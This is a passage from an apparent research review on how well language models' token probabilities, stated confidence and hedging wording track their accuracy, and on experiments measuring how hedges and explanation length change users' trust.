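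The calibration gap can be negative on easy questions. On reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, o3 got 98% right but stated an average confidence of 76%, for an ECE of 0.22. A user who fully believed every answer would have an ECE of 0.02, so the calibration gap would be −0.20.

### Bias towards a model's own answers

A model's assessment of an answer depends on whose answer it appears to be. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed identical answers to MMLU questions in either the model's turn of a conversation or the user's. They then measured the model's confidence using P(True), a stated percentage, and a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers.

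Six open models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn, by an average of 16 points on P(True), 18 on stated percentages and 27 on the verbal scale. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

The researchers put each of the four options into the model's turn, one at a time, rather than letting the model choose, so the framing alone caused the higher confidence in answers presented as the model's own. A model's confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn and 198% to 315% for answers in the model's turn. Confidence was therefore too high in both cases, and much more so in the model's turn, which suggests that models are too trusting of themselves rather than too sceptical of users.

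Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, which improved calibration. However, three quarters of the answers in the main test were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration, and a uniform reduction wouldn't improve the ranking of right and wrong answers. Some wrong answers got almost no confidence when presented as the user's but up to 60% when presented as the model's, which suggests that the model's bias toward its own answers also affects ranking. The researchers didn't measure AUC.

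When Kim and Kang supplied answers without saying whose they were, models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it was higher for wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Michael and colleagues told models that a set of ready-made answers, about half of them wrong, were the models' own. Claude Sonnet 4 stated an average confidence of 96% in these answers and o3 stated 54%, so the size of the problem varies a lot between models.

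The bias may have affected the trivia result in the original experiment. Steyvers and colleagues showed GPT-4o mini its answers in a new prompt, which is probably closer to presenting them as a user's, and the model was underconfident. If the answers had appeared in its own turn, P(True) might have been higher and its calibration error lower, which would have widened the small calibration gap on trivia.

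Training models to follow instructions adds more error to their token probabilities than the conversation format does. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared the six models with their base versions, which had not had this training. People normally chat with the trained versions. On MMLU, the average ECE of the answer letters' probabilities was 0.06 for the base versions and 0.22 for the trained versions in conversation format. The format accounted for less than 0.03 of this increase.

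### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which changes what the probability of the answer token measures. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the probability that it answers C is close to 1, even if the reasoning is wrong.

Let $q$ be the question, $r$ a chain of reasoning and $a$ an answer. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ is

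$$p(a\mid q)=\sum_r p(r\mid q)\,p(a\mid q,r)$$

The probability of the final token is only $p(a\mid q,r)$, the probability of answer $a$ given question $q$ and the one chain of reasoning $r$ that the model happened to write. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, and its reasoning leads to C six times and to A four times. The final letter may have a probability near 1 every time, even though the model chooses C only about 60% of the time. The model's uncertainty is in which chain it writes, and one way to measure it is to run the question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree.

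Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models on maths problems. Their results for Qwen3 8B with reasoning turned on show that the final tokens can reveal little about whether an answer is right. The table also includes two other measures, P(True) and the average token probability over the whole response, as well as a hypothetical measure that gives every answer a confidence of 0.955, for comparison.

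| Problem set | Accuracy | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, P(True) | ECE, whole response | ECE, constant 0.955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.144 | 0.145 |
| SVAMP | 97.2% | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

In every row, the expected calibration error (ECE) for the answer tokens equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if every answer had a confidence of 1.0. P(True) was only slightly better.

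Ma and colleagues recommend averaging token probability over the whole response, because this gave a lower ECE than using only the answer tokens for every model and problem set. But for this model, the constant does just as well. The low ECE on GSM8K and SVAMP could mean only that the average token probability happened to be close to the model's accuracy. There is some evidence that average token probability carries a real signal, since with Llama 3.1 8B it tended to rise during responses that ended in a right answer and fall during those that ended in a wrong one. ECE doesn't measure how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

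The researchers also found that about 50 graded examples were enough to remap the confidence values and substantially reduce expected calibration error (ECE). But remapping can't separate right answers from wrong ones when they all start with a confidence near 1.

Reasoning may make stated confidence more accurate. On the life-expectancy questions, the correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability averaged 0.94 for the five models that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models, and 0.48 for the other six. Memory may explain some of this difference, since o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used specific figures from the life tables in at least half of their responses. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in only one response out of 751 and still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04. These questions also suit reasoning unusually well, because a model can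 work out the probability as part of the answer. On the logic questions, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 3.7 overestimated its accuracy by 39 points.

### Which models still expose token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read its token probabilities, but companies decide whether to make them available for commercial models. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, so their probabilities are presumably available when reasoning is off. GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't have it, and neither does the company's most capable model, whose settings run from "low" to "max" according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

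This restriction predates GPT-6. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message rejecting requests for log-probabilities from reasoning models, but reports getting some from GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.2's reasoning effort defaults to "none", which may be why Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could measure its P(True).

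Evidence about other companies is older. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024 because neither supplied log-probabilities. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting them from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reply confirmed that Gemini didn't yet support them through the interface modelled on OpenAI's, though Google's own interface may differ. Michael and colleagues couldn't get usable token probabilities from o3 or DeepSeek's models.

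Turning reasoning off to get the probabilities only partly solves the problem, because the model may then give different answers. Its confidence in those is weak evidence about the answers users see when reasoning is on.

### How the choice of signal changes the gap

Replacing token probabilities with stated confidence can shrink the discrimination gap without any improvement in users' judgement. On exam questions, users' confidence in GPT-3.5's answers had an AUC of 0.589, compared with 0.751 for the model's token probabilities. The model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.52 on the medical questions. If it had the same AUC on the exam questions, the discrimination gap would be −0.07 instead of 0.16. The two sets of questions differ, so the comparison is rough.

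The meaning of the gap also depends on how the model's confidence is measured. With token probabilities, the gap is how much better the model's own computations separate right answers from wrong ones than users do. When the model states its confidence, the gap is roughly what users would gain by asking for a number and relying on it. Users of GPT-3.5 would gain almost nothing this way on medical questions.

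After long reasoning, a model's final tokens may give every answer a confidence near 1. A user who believes every answer then has the same ECE and AUC as the model, so both gaps are close to zero even though neither the model's confidence nor the user's separates right answers from wrong ones. Rewording the answers to match the final tokens couldn't help, because those tokens contain no doubt to convey. Another measure, such as how often repeated runs agree, might still provide a useful signal, and comparing the user's confidence with that measure would reveal the gap.

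A large gap is in some ways more hopeful than a small one, because it means the model's confidence contains information that users could be given. But passing on that information perfectly would only raise users' AUC from about 0.6 to about 0.75 on the multiple-choice questions. In the simulation with 25% errors, a user at that level who wanted to cut errors to 5% would still have to reject between 28% and 52% of the right answers.

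## Text analyses of whether a model's wording conveys its confidence

Users can benefit from a model's confidence only if the model's wording changes with that confidence. Researchers can check this without recruiting users by scoring how sure the text sounds, estimating how sure the model is, and comparing the two. By this test, models given no special instructions sound almost equally sure whatever their confidence. Instructing them to express doubt improves the match, but part of the improvement may come from hedging more overall rather than hedging where they are less sure.

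### A measure of faithful wording, step by step

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. After a model answers a question, a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, splits the response into separate assertions. For example, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" contains two, one about his job and one about his birth year. Gemini then scores each assertion's decisiveness from 0 to 1, based on how sure the wording sounds.

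The researchers estimate confidence from repeated answers rather than from token probabilities. They generate 20 more responses to the same question, and Gemini judges whether each one supports the assertion. A response counts as 1 if it supports the assertion, 0 if it doesn't and 0.5 if the judgement doesn't apply. The average is the model's confidence in the assertion. For a response with $N$ assertions $A_1$ to $A_N$, the faithfulness score is

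$$F=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_n)-\mathrm{conf}(A_n)\bigr|$$

Suppose the statement about Obama's job has a decisiveness of 1 and all 20 responses support it, for a confidence of 1. The statement about his birth year has a decisiveness of 0.5, and 16 of the 20 responses support it, for a confidence of 0.8. The differences between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.3, which average 0.15, so the response scores 0.85.

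A model that never hedged would do well on a simple average of these scores on easy questions, because it is sure of most answers. Liu and colleagues therefore sort the responses into ten equally wide bands of confidence and give each band the same weight. Their score, cMFG, is 1 if the wording matches the confidence in every band.

Scores below 1 are harder to interpret. Take responses with one assertion each and confidence spread evenly from 0 to 1. A model whose wording always has the same decisiveness $d$ then gets

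$$\mathrm{cMFG}(d)=1-\int_0^1|d-v|\,dv=1-\frac{d^2+(1-d)^2}{2}$$

A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, while one that always sounds half sure scores 0.75, even though its wording carries no information about its confidence. Liu and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score for random decisiveness, but under this formula a model that chose its decisiveness uniformly at random would average 0.67. A model's score could therefore rise from 0.5 to 0.75 just because it started to hedge every answer.

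Very low scores are suspect for a different reason. If every band contains one-assertion responses, even the worst possible wording scores at least 0.2. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini both scored 0.00 on one set of questions, so some bands were probably empty.

Without instructions to express uncertainty, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 across the ten sets. They often didn't hedge at all, and their mean decisiveness was close to 1 even when their confidence was very low. Liu and colleagues then tried four short instructions to express uncertainty. With the best prompt for each model and set of questions, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

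The researchers also calculated rank correlations between average decisiveness and average confidence. Hedging every answer can't inflate these correlations. For 14 of the 16 models, they were between −0.22 and 0.23, and none was statistically significant. The correlations are a coarse check because they compare averages over whole sets of questions, but they suggest that the models didn't sound less sure on the material they were less sure about.

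These analyses depend on Gemini rating expressed doubt roughly as people do. On 300 short answers with added hedges, its scores correlated at 0.67 with human ratings of the same hedges. On 800 texts of varying length, the correlation was 0.68. Both correlations are moderate, but a scoring prompt from earlier research reached only 0.21 on the short answers.

### What a hedge means to the model

A model might use "perhaps" whenever it is fairly sure. A judge who takes the word in its usual sense would mark this as unfaithful, but a user who learned the habit could still tell how confident the model was. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such model-specific meanings in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions.

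They asked each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, then averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences containing a given phrase. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the phrase's value for that model is 0.8. They again estimated confidence by comparing repeated answers.

These values were fairly accurate on new questions from the same set, where they differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. On other sets, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a user who had learned what GPT-5's hedges mean on one kind of question would misjudge its confidence by about 26 percentage points on another.

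The phrases also had similar values. Within a set of questions, their standard deviation was 8% to 29% of their mean, and 16% for GPT-5. If GPT-5's phrases averaged 0.8, a typical one would be within about 0.13 of that. The models' confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1, so there was plenty of variation for the hedges to convey.

Most models ranked the phrases in much the same order from one set to another. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for the open model Qwen3 32B. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, and without it these correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. The correlation for the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B did not change. Most of the stable information was in whether the model hedged at all, so a user may do better to treat any hedge as a reason to check the answer than to compare "probably" with "I believe".

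### What a hedge means to people

People don't agree on the strength of these phrases either. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three speakers of each of five languages rate phrases GPT-4o had used, and sorted the ratings into weak, moderate and strong certainty. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters scored 0.45 in English and 0.44 in French, but 0.26 in Mandarin. Agreement was this low even with only three categories, so two readers could easily take the same phrase to express different levels of certainty.

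Readers interpret the same phrase differently, which adds an error that a model can't remove by using its phrases consistently. Suppose a model writes "likely" only when its confidence is 0.9, and 90% of those answers are right. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 70% will be underconfident by 20 percentage points, while one who takes it to mean 90% will be perfectly calibrated. Liu and Cohan compared models' confidence when they used each phrase with how decisive the phrase sounds to people. In the models they plotted, the mismatch tended to be larger for phrases the model used when it was more confident.

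Languages also have different conventions for expressing certainty, and models follow them to some extent. Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o with examples that contained both hedges and expressions of certainty. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak. The share of strong phrases was 80% in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English.

Rathi and colleagues call the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong the overconfidence rate. The table compares it with the error rate over all answers (100% minus the accuracy they report), which gives a rough idea of how much strong wording conveys about whether an answer is right. The study used translated MMLU exam questions.

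| Language | GPT-4o, all answers wrong | GPT-4o, strongly worded answers wrong | Llama 3.1 8B, all answers wrong | Llama 3.1 8B, strongly worded answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% | 11% | 41% | 38% |
| French | 24% | 16% | 63% | 63% |
| German | 22% | 15% | 77% | 77% |
| Japanese | 23% | 15% | 69% | 70% |

GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong less often than its answers in general. Outside English, Llama's strong wording was almost no guide to whether an answer was correct. The model's overconfidence rate was twice as high in German as in English, mainly because it got twice as many questions wrong in German, where it did slightly worse than guessing.

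The researchers recruited 45 bilingual speakers each for French, German and Japanese. Participants saw hard geography questions, half in English and half in their other language. They saw only the opening of a reply to each question, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the opening was strongly worded, they relied on the answer 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

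Rathi and colleagues multiply reliance by the overconfidence rate to get overreliance risk, the chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the user relies on it anyway. For GPT-4o, this risk was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 25% and 55%. The Japanese speakers also relied more on hedged answers when reading them in Japanese than in English, so the greater number of hedges in Japanese protected them less than it might seem.

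The product combines errors on exam questions with reliance on geography questions, and participants never saw an answer they might have recognised as wrong. It also covers only strongly worded answers, which made up less than half of GPT-4o's answers in Japanese. It is more useful for comparing languages than for predicting how often real users will be misled.

### Reasoning models

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is full of expressions of certainty and doubt. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored the wording of individual reasoning steps from seven models, including some without reasoning training for comparison. They used three estimates of confidence. The first uses only token probabilities. The second combines token probabilities with the model's internal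 activations and carries confidence over from earlier steps. The third measures agreement among ten alternative continuations from the same point.

An eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 76% of a set of legal questions correctly, and its wording had an average decisiveness of 0.67. On a very hard expert exam, it answered 6% correctly, with an average decisiveness of 0.68. Wording that matched the model's confidence wouldn't have warned users of the lower accuracy, because two of the three confidence estimates were slightly higher on the exam.

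How faithful the models appeared also depended on which estimate of confidence was used. Across whole passages of reasoning, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with agreement among continuations. Token probabilities depend closely on the exact wording, which may explain some of the higher correlation. Measuring agreement among continuations keeps the earlier reasoning fixed, so it misses any uncertainty about which line of reasoning the model writes.

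Reasoning training can make a model sound less sure than it is. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other researchers had trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The trained version's reasoning contained more hesitation and self-correction. On graduate-level questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, but the activation-based estimate of confidence rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The faithfulness score, a variant of cMFG adjusted for empty bands, fell from 0.82 to 0.53.

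Such training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen3 8B scored 0.55 on the expert exam, and a model built on the same base but trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 0.79. The second model sounded surer and had lower confidence, so its wording was closer to its confidence.

These scores apply to the reasoning, which users may skip or never see. Reasoning that expresses doubt can still lead to an answer stated without qualification.

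### Why wording sounds too sure

#### Training on human preferences

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that nine models from 2023 expressed certainty or doubt in only about one answer in twenty unless prompted to. The paper traced this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict which responses people will choose and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

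Base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the versions trained on human feedback did the reverse. Zhou and colleagues then used an open reward model to score differently worded replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

In the human preference data used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so annotators seem to have disliked hedging rather than liked certainty. The difference in hedging is small, and some hedged responses may have been rejected because their content was worse. The reward model's scores are better evidence of a penalty for the wording itself, but they come from a single model.

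Liu and colleagues' correlations between decisiveness and confidence partly support this explanation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.65 in the base version and −0.09 in the version trained to follow instructions. For Tulu 3 8B, an open model with published training stages, it was 0.40 before training on preferences and −0.08 after. But Qwen 2.5 7B had a correlation of only 0.14 to begin with, and Tulu's cMFG without special instructions was 0.40 both before and after. Preference training may well weaken the link between wording and confidence, but it can't be the whole explanation if the link was already weak in some models.

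#### Commitment to an answer

Steyvers and colleagues conjecture that a model may also sound too sure because it is committed to the answer it has already written. Their experiment would have encouraged this, since it had the model explain an answer that was already fixed.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested a related idea using ratings instead of hedges. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". If ratings reflect only how likely the answer is to be right, they should predict this choice mainly to the extent that they predict correctness.

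Verbal ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness. In four models without reasoning, tested on two sets of questions, the AUC of verbal ratings was typically 0.13 higher for the decision than for correctness, compared with a typical difference of 0.02 for token probabilities. Kumaran then removed the part of the verbal ratings shared with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness only about as well as guessing, with a median AUC of 0.49. In four reasoning models, verbal ratings again predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 tests.

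Kumaran also examined the internal activations of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, just after it had answered. A simple classifier could use them to predict the model's later decision on whether to stand by its answer with an AUC of 0.94, but could predict correctness with an AUC of only about 0.66. So the activations already reflected a readiness to stand by the answer before the model was asked to decide.

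This fits the conjecture but doesn't quite test it, because the comparison doesn't show what the ratings would have been if the model had not yet written an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues came closer to a test with an experiment in which models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn. But both experiments used ratings or probabilities, and a model's spontaneous hedges might behave differently.

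#### Separate internal signals

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain good information about their accuracy but don't use it when they state their confidence. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which represent text at each layer as a long list of numbers. They fitted one weighted sum of these numbers to predict how often the model gets a question right, and another to predict the confidence it states.

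For Qwen, the first sum correlated at 0.80 with the share of right answers in repeated runs, even though the prompt never mentioned confidence. The weights of the two sums were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would be the same direction and 0 a right angle).

The low similarity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Two weighted sums of a model's activations can also rise and fall together, even if their weights are unrelated, when the activations themselves are correlated. A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers changed the activations directly. When they added different multiples of a "confidence direction" to Mistral's activations, its average stated confidence on maths problems ranged from 23% to 99%. In this test the model only rated its confidence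 and didn't solve the problems.

Miao and Ungar compared the two signals in Qwen using directions derived from differences in average activations. The similarity between the directions was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same response. Something about producing an answer seems to disturb the rating, as the commitment explanation would predict. But the prompts differed in both the reasoning and the presence of an answer, so it isn't clear which of them matters. It also isn't clear whether the two signals are related in the same way in much larger models.

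### Making hedges follow confidence

#### Gains scored by another model

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Liu and colleagues tried twelve prompting strategies, such as giving worked examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning and having the model revise its first response. On three sets of factual questions, the best strategy raised cMFG by up to 0.08 over a simple instruction to express uncertainty. No strategy helped every model on every set.

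The paper's own method, MetaFaith, has a language model write a system prompt that describes the target model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives example hedges. The table shows the average cMFG on PopQA, a set of factual questions, for the simple instruction, prompts containing only the example hedges, and full MetaFaith prompts. Ranges cover the prompts written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

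| Model | Simple instruction | Hedge examples only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The examples of hedges alone account for at least half of each gain, though Liu and colleagues consider the description of self-awareness crucial. None of the scores is higher than 0.75, which a model could get by always sounding half sure.

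Liu and Cohan's results add to this doubt. They gave four models a prompt of the same kind and measured how much the models' confidence differed from one hedge to another. The spread shrank for all four, from 29% to 13% of the mean for Llama 3.1 8B and from 22% to 15% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the prompt had taught the models to choose hedges by confidence, the spread should have grown. A good part of the improvement probably comes from the models hedging more overall.

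The gains carried over to other questions. The same prompts worked across all ten sets, which included maths, science and common sense, and largely preserved accuracy. On average over the ten sets, the prompts raised cMFG by up to 0.24 compared with the simple instruction. But when Gani and colleagues tried a prompt of this kind on reasoning models, accuracy improved while average faithfulness hardly changed on any of their three estimates.

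Methods designed to make a model's confidence match its accuracy may not help its wording convey that confidence. When Liu and colleagues added a method that has the model list facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, GPT-4o mini's cMFG on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.21. Another method, which gives more weight to relevant words when estimating uncertainty, lowered every score to between 0.10 and 0.17. These scores are again lower than bad wording alone could produce if responses made one assertion each and fell in every confidence band, so the size of the harm is doubtful. Temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities uniformly, had mixed effects.

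Miao and Ungar changed the models' activations instead of the prompt. Their method estimates accuracy from the activations, then pushes the stated confidence towards that estimate. They report that it improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The method uses two separate passes so that adjusting the confidence doesn't affect the answer. It needs access to the model's internals, and it produces numbers, which someone would still have to turn into phrases that people read correctly.

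#### Gains scored by people

This research has relied much less on human readers. Liu and colleagues asked annotators to compare responses written with MetaFaith prompts to responses written with the simple instruction, and the annotators chose the MetaFaith responses in 83% of the comparisons. They agreed closely with one another.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the dislike of hedges that Zhou and colleagues found. Both sets of responses came from models told to express uncertainty, so annotators weren't choosing between hedged and plain text. People may well prefer well-written hedges to clumsy ones and still prefer an answer without hedges to either.

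The win rate is also a measure of preference. A reader can find a response more reliable and helpful without being any better at telling whether it is right. Measuring that ability requires experiments that ask readers for their own estimates or train models on listeners' reactions.

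## Experiments on how hedging and length change users' estimates

People usually trust a model's answer less when researchers make it sound less sure. This can correct general overconfidence, but it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if their confidence falls more for the wrong ones. When hedges appear equally often on right and wrong answers, there is little evidence that hedging alone lowers confidence more for the wrong ones.

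### Nine styles of explanation

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. Of 179 new participants, 60 judged GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, 60 judged PaLM 2's, and 59 judged GPT-4o mini's answers to trivia questions. As before, each person estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was right.

The prompts told the model to say that it was not sure, somewhat sure or sure of its answer. Each level of certainty came in three lengths, making nine styles. Prompts that didn't mention length produced the long explanations, and prompts that asked for as few words as possible produced the short ones. The third length included only the answer and the stated level of certainty. Participants saw each question once, in one style, and the researchers showed each question about equally often in all nine.

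The table shows the short versions for the question about the colliding carts, to which GPT-3.5 had correctly answered [A], velocity.

| Certainty | How the explanation begins | Reason it goes on to give |
|---|---|---|
| Low | "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" | The carts may have different velocities before and after the collision |
| Medium | "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]" | The carts are stuck together, so they move in the same direction |
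| High | "I am sure that the answer is [A]" | Velocity is conserved in collisions, so the carts end up with the same one |

The instruction to sound unsure changed the reasons given for the answer as well as the opening words. The low-certainty version includes a reason to doubt the answer. The high-certainty version supports a correct answer with the false claim that collisions conserve velocity, when they actually conserve momentum. In the versions that gave reasons, readers may therefore have reacted to those reasons as well as to the hedge.

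Each step to more certain wording raised users' confidence. For all three models, the Bayes factor was above 100 both for the step from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" and for the step from "somewhat sure" to "sure". This means the data were more than 100 times as likely if the wording made a difference as if it made none. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, so a small but very consistent effect can have a large Bayes factor.

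Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on an answer after reading different opening phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The rates roughly followed the phrases' intended order of confidence, though the weakest phrases contain two expressions of doubt, "not sure" and "maybe". Some near-synonyms got different rates, such as 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's". But all the rates are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

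### Longer explanations

Length also raised confidence. Combining results for three models, Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones (Bayes factor 25), and more confident in answers with short explanations than in those without reasons (Bayes factor above 100). The long explanations had a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, 64 for PaLM 2 and 95 for GPT-4o mini. The medians were 24 to 34 words for short explanations and 9 for the versions without reasons.

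Longer explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. The Bayes factor for this difference was 0.23, so the data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on AUC. Participants who saw only "I am sure that the answer is [A]" could still judge the answer by their own knowledge or by how hard the question looked, and the reasons apparently added nothing useful to that.

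Both AUCs are lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 that participants achieved with default explanations. The hedges are a likely cause. The researchers had spread them evenly over the questions, so a right answer was about as likely as a wrong one to come with "I am not sure". Relying on the hedges would therefore not have helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

This experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of content, since longer explanations usually contain more reasons. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied detail more directly by changing the number of citations, facts and statistics in a response. They also varied confidence over three levels, using hedges such as "might" and "possibly" or firm words such as "clearly" and "proven". Their 304 participants, all in the United States, judged factual claims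 and opinions by setting a slider between 0% and 100% before and after seeing the AI's response. The slider couldn't be set to 50%, so participants had to take a side.

Wu and colleagues found that detailed responses with a medium level of confidence changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also moved people towards the AI's position, but were less effective at getting them to change sides. In contrast, Steyvers and colleagues found that users' estimates rose steadily with each step in certainty. One possible reason for the difference is that participants in the Wu study had already taken a position, and someone who disagrees with a claim may resist being told that it is "clearly" true. Participants in the Steyvers study gave no estimate before they read the explanation.

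Wu and colleagues measured change in belief rather than accuracy. Because the opinions had no right answer, moving towards the AI's position could not be counted as an improvement. The experiment therefore adds to the evidence that detail persuades people, but it did not test whether detail helps them judge.

It also found that participants moved away from the AI's position in a surprisingly large number of trials, often because they had misread that position. These moves were more common when the AI expressed low confidence, so some of the drop in agreement after a hedge may come from people who are unsure what the answer is, rather than from people who understand it and doubt it.

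### What a hedge must do to improve discrimination

Suppose every answer has a hedge that lowers a user's confidence by 20 percentage points. The estimates keep their order, so the AUC doesn't change, but calibration may still improve. On the ten answers from the earlier example, the imaginary user who always says 80% would become the one who always says 60%. That user is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are right.

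For the hedge to help with that, confidence must fall more for wrong answers on average. The model can achieve this by hedging wrong answers more often. Let $q_W$ be the share of wrong answers with a hedge and $q_R$ the share of right answers with one. If the user would otherwise give every answer the same confidence, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{q_W-q_R}{2}$$

If three of the four wrong answers and two of the six right ones have a hedge, the AUC is 0.5 + (0.75 − 0.33)/2, or about 0.71. If hedges are equally common on right and wrong answers, the AUC is 0.5, however strongly the user reacts to them. In that case, a user who could already partly tell right answers from wrong ones would usually get worse at it, because the hedges would add noise to their ranking.

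A hedge placed at random might also help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. It might prompt them to reread the explanation or look the answer up, and they might then doubt wrong answers more often than right ones. Random hedges are a good way to test whether this happens because any improvement must come from the reader.

People's intuitions can also favor wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested users on questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot. When users saw only the model's answer, with no explanation or sources, they agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. If agreement counts as a confidence of 1 and disagreement as 0, the AUC is 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers attribute this result to deliberately choosing hard questions and don't expect it to hold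 generally. On questions like these, though, equal doubt about every answer would still leave users preferring the wrong ones.

### Random hedges on medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of randomly assigned hedges by asking 404 people in the United States to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw responses attributed to a fictional search engine, "AI system A". The researchers had taken these responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

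One group saw the responses without hedges. A second saw first-person hedges on half of them, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…", and a third saw impersonal hedges on half, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems…". A fourth group answered without any AI responses. The researchers chose at random which responses to hedge, so the hedges weren't tied to correctness. The hedged and unhedged versions differed only in their opening words, so this experiment isolates the effect of the hedge better than one in which the model rewrites the whole explanation.

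Participants who saw first-person hedges gave the same answer as the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% when the AI didn't hedge. They were also more accurate, at 72.8% compared with 63.9%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, with 77.6% agreement and 67.9% accuracy, and neither figure differed significantly from the group without hedges. Participants who had no AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, which is not surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time and people could search the web.

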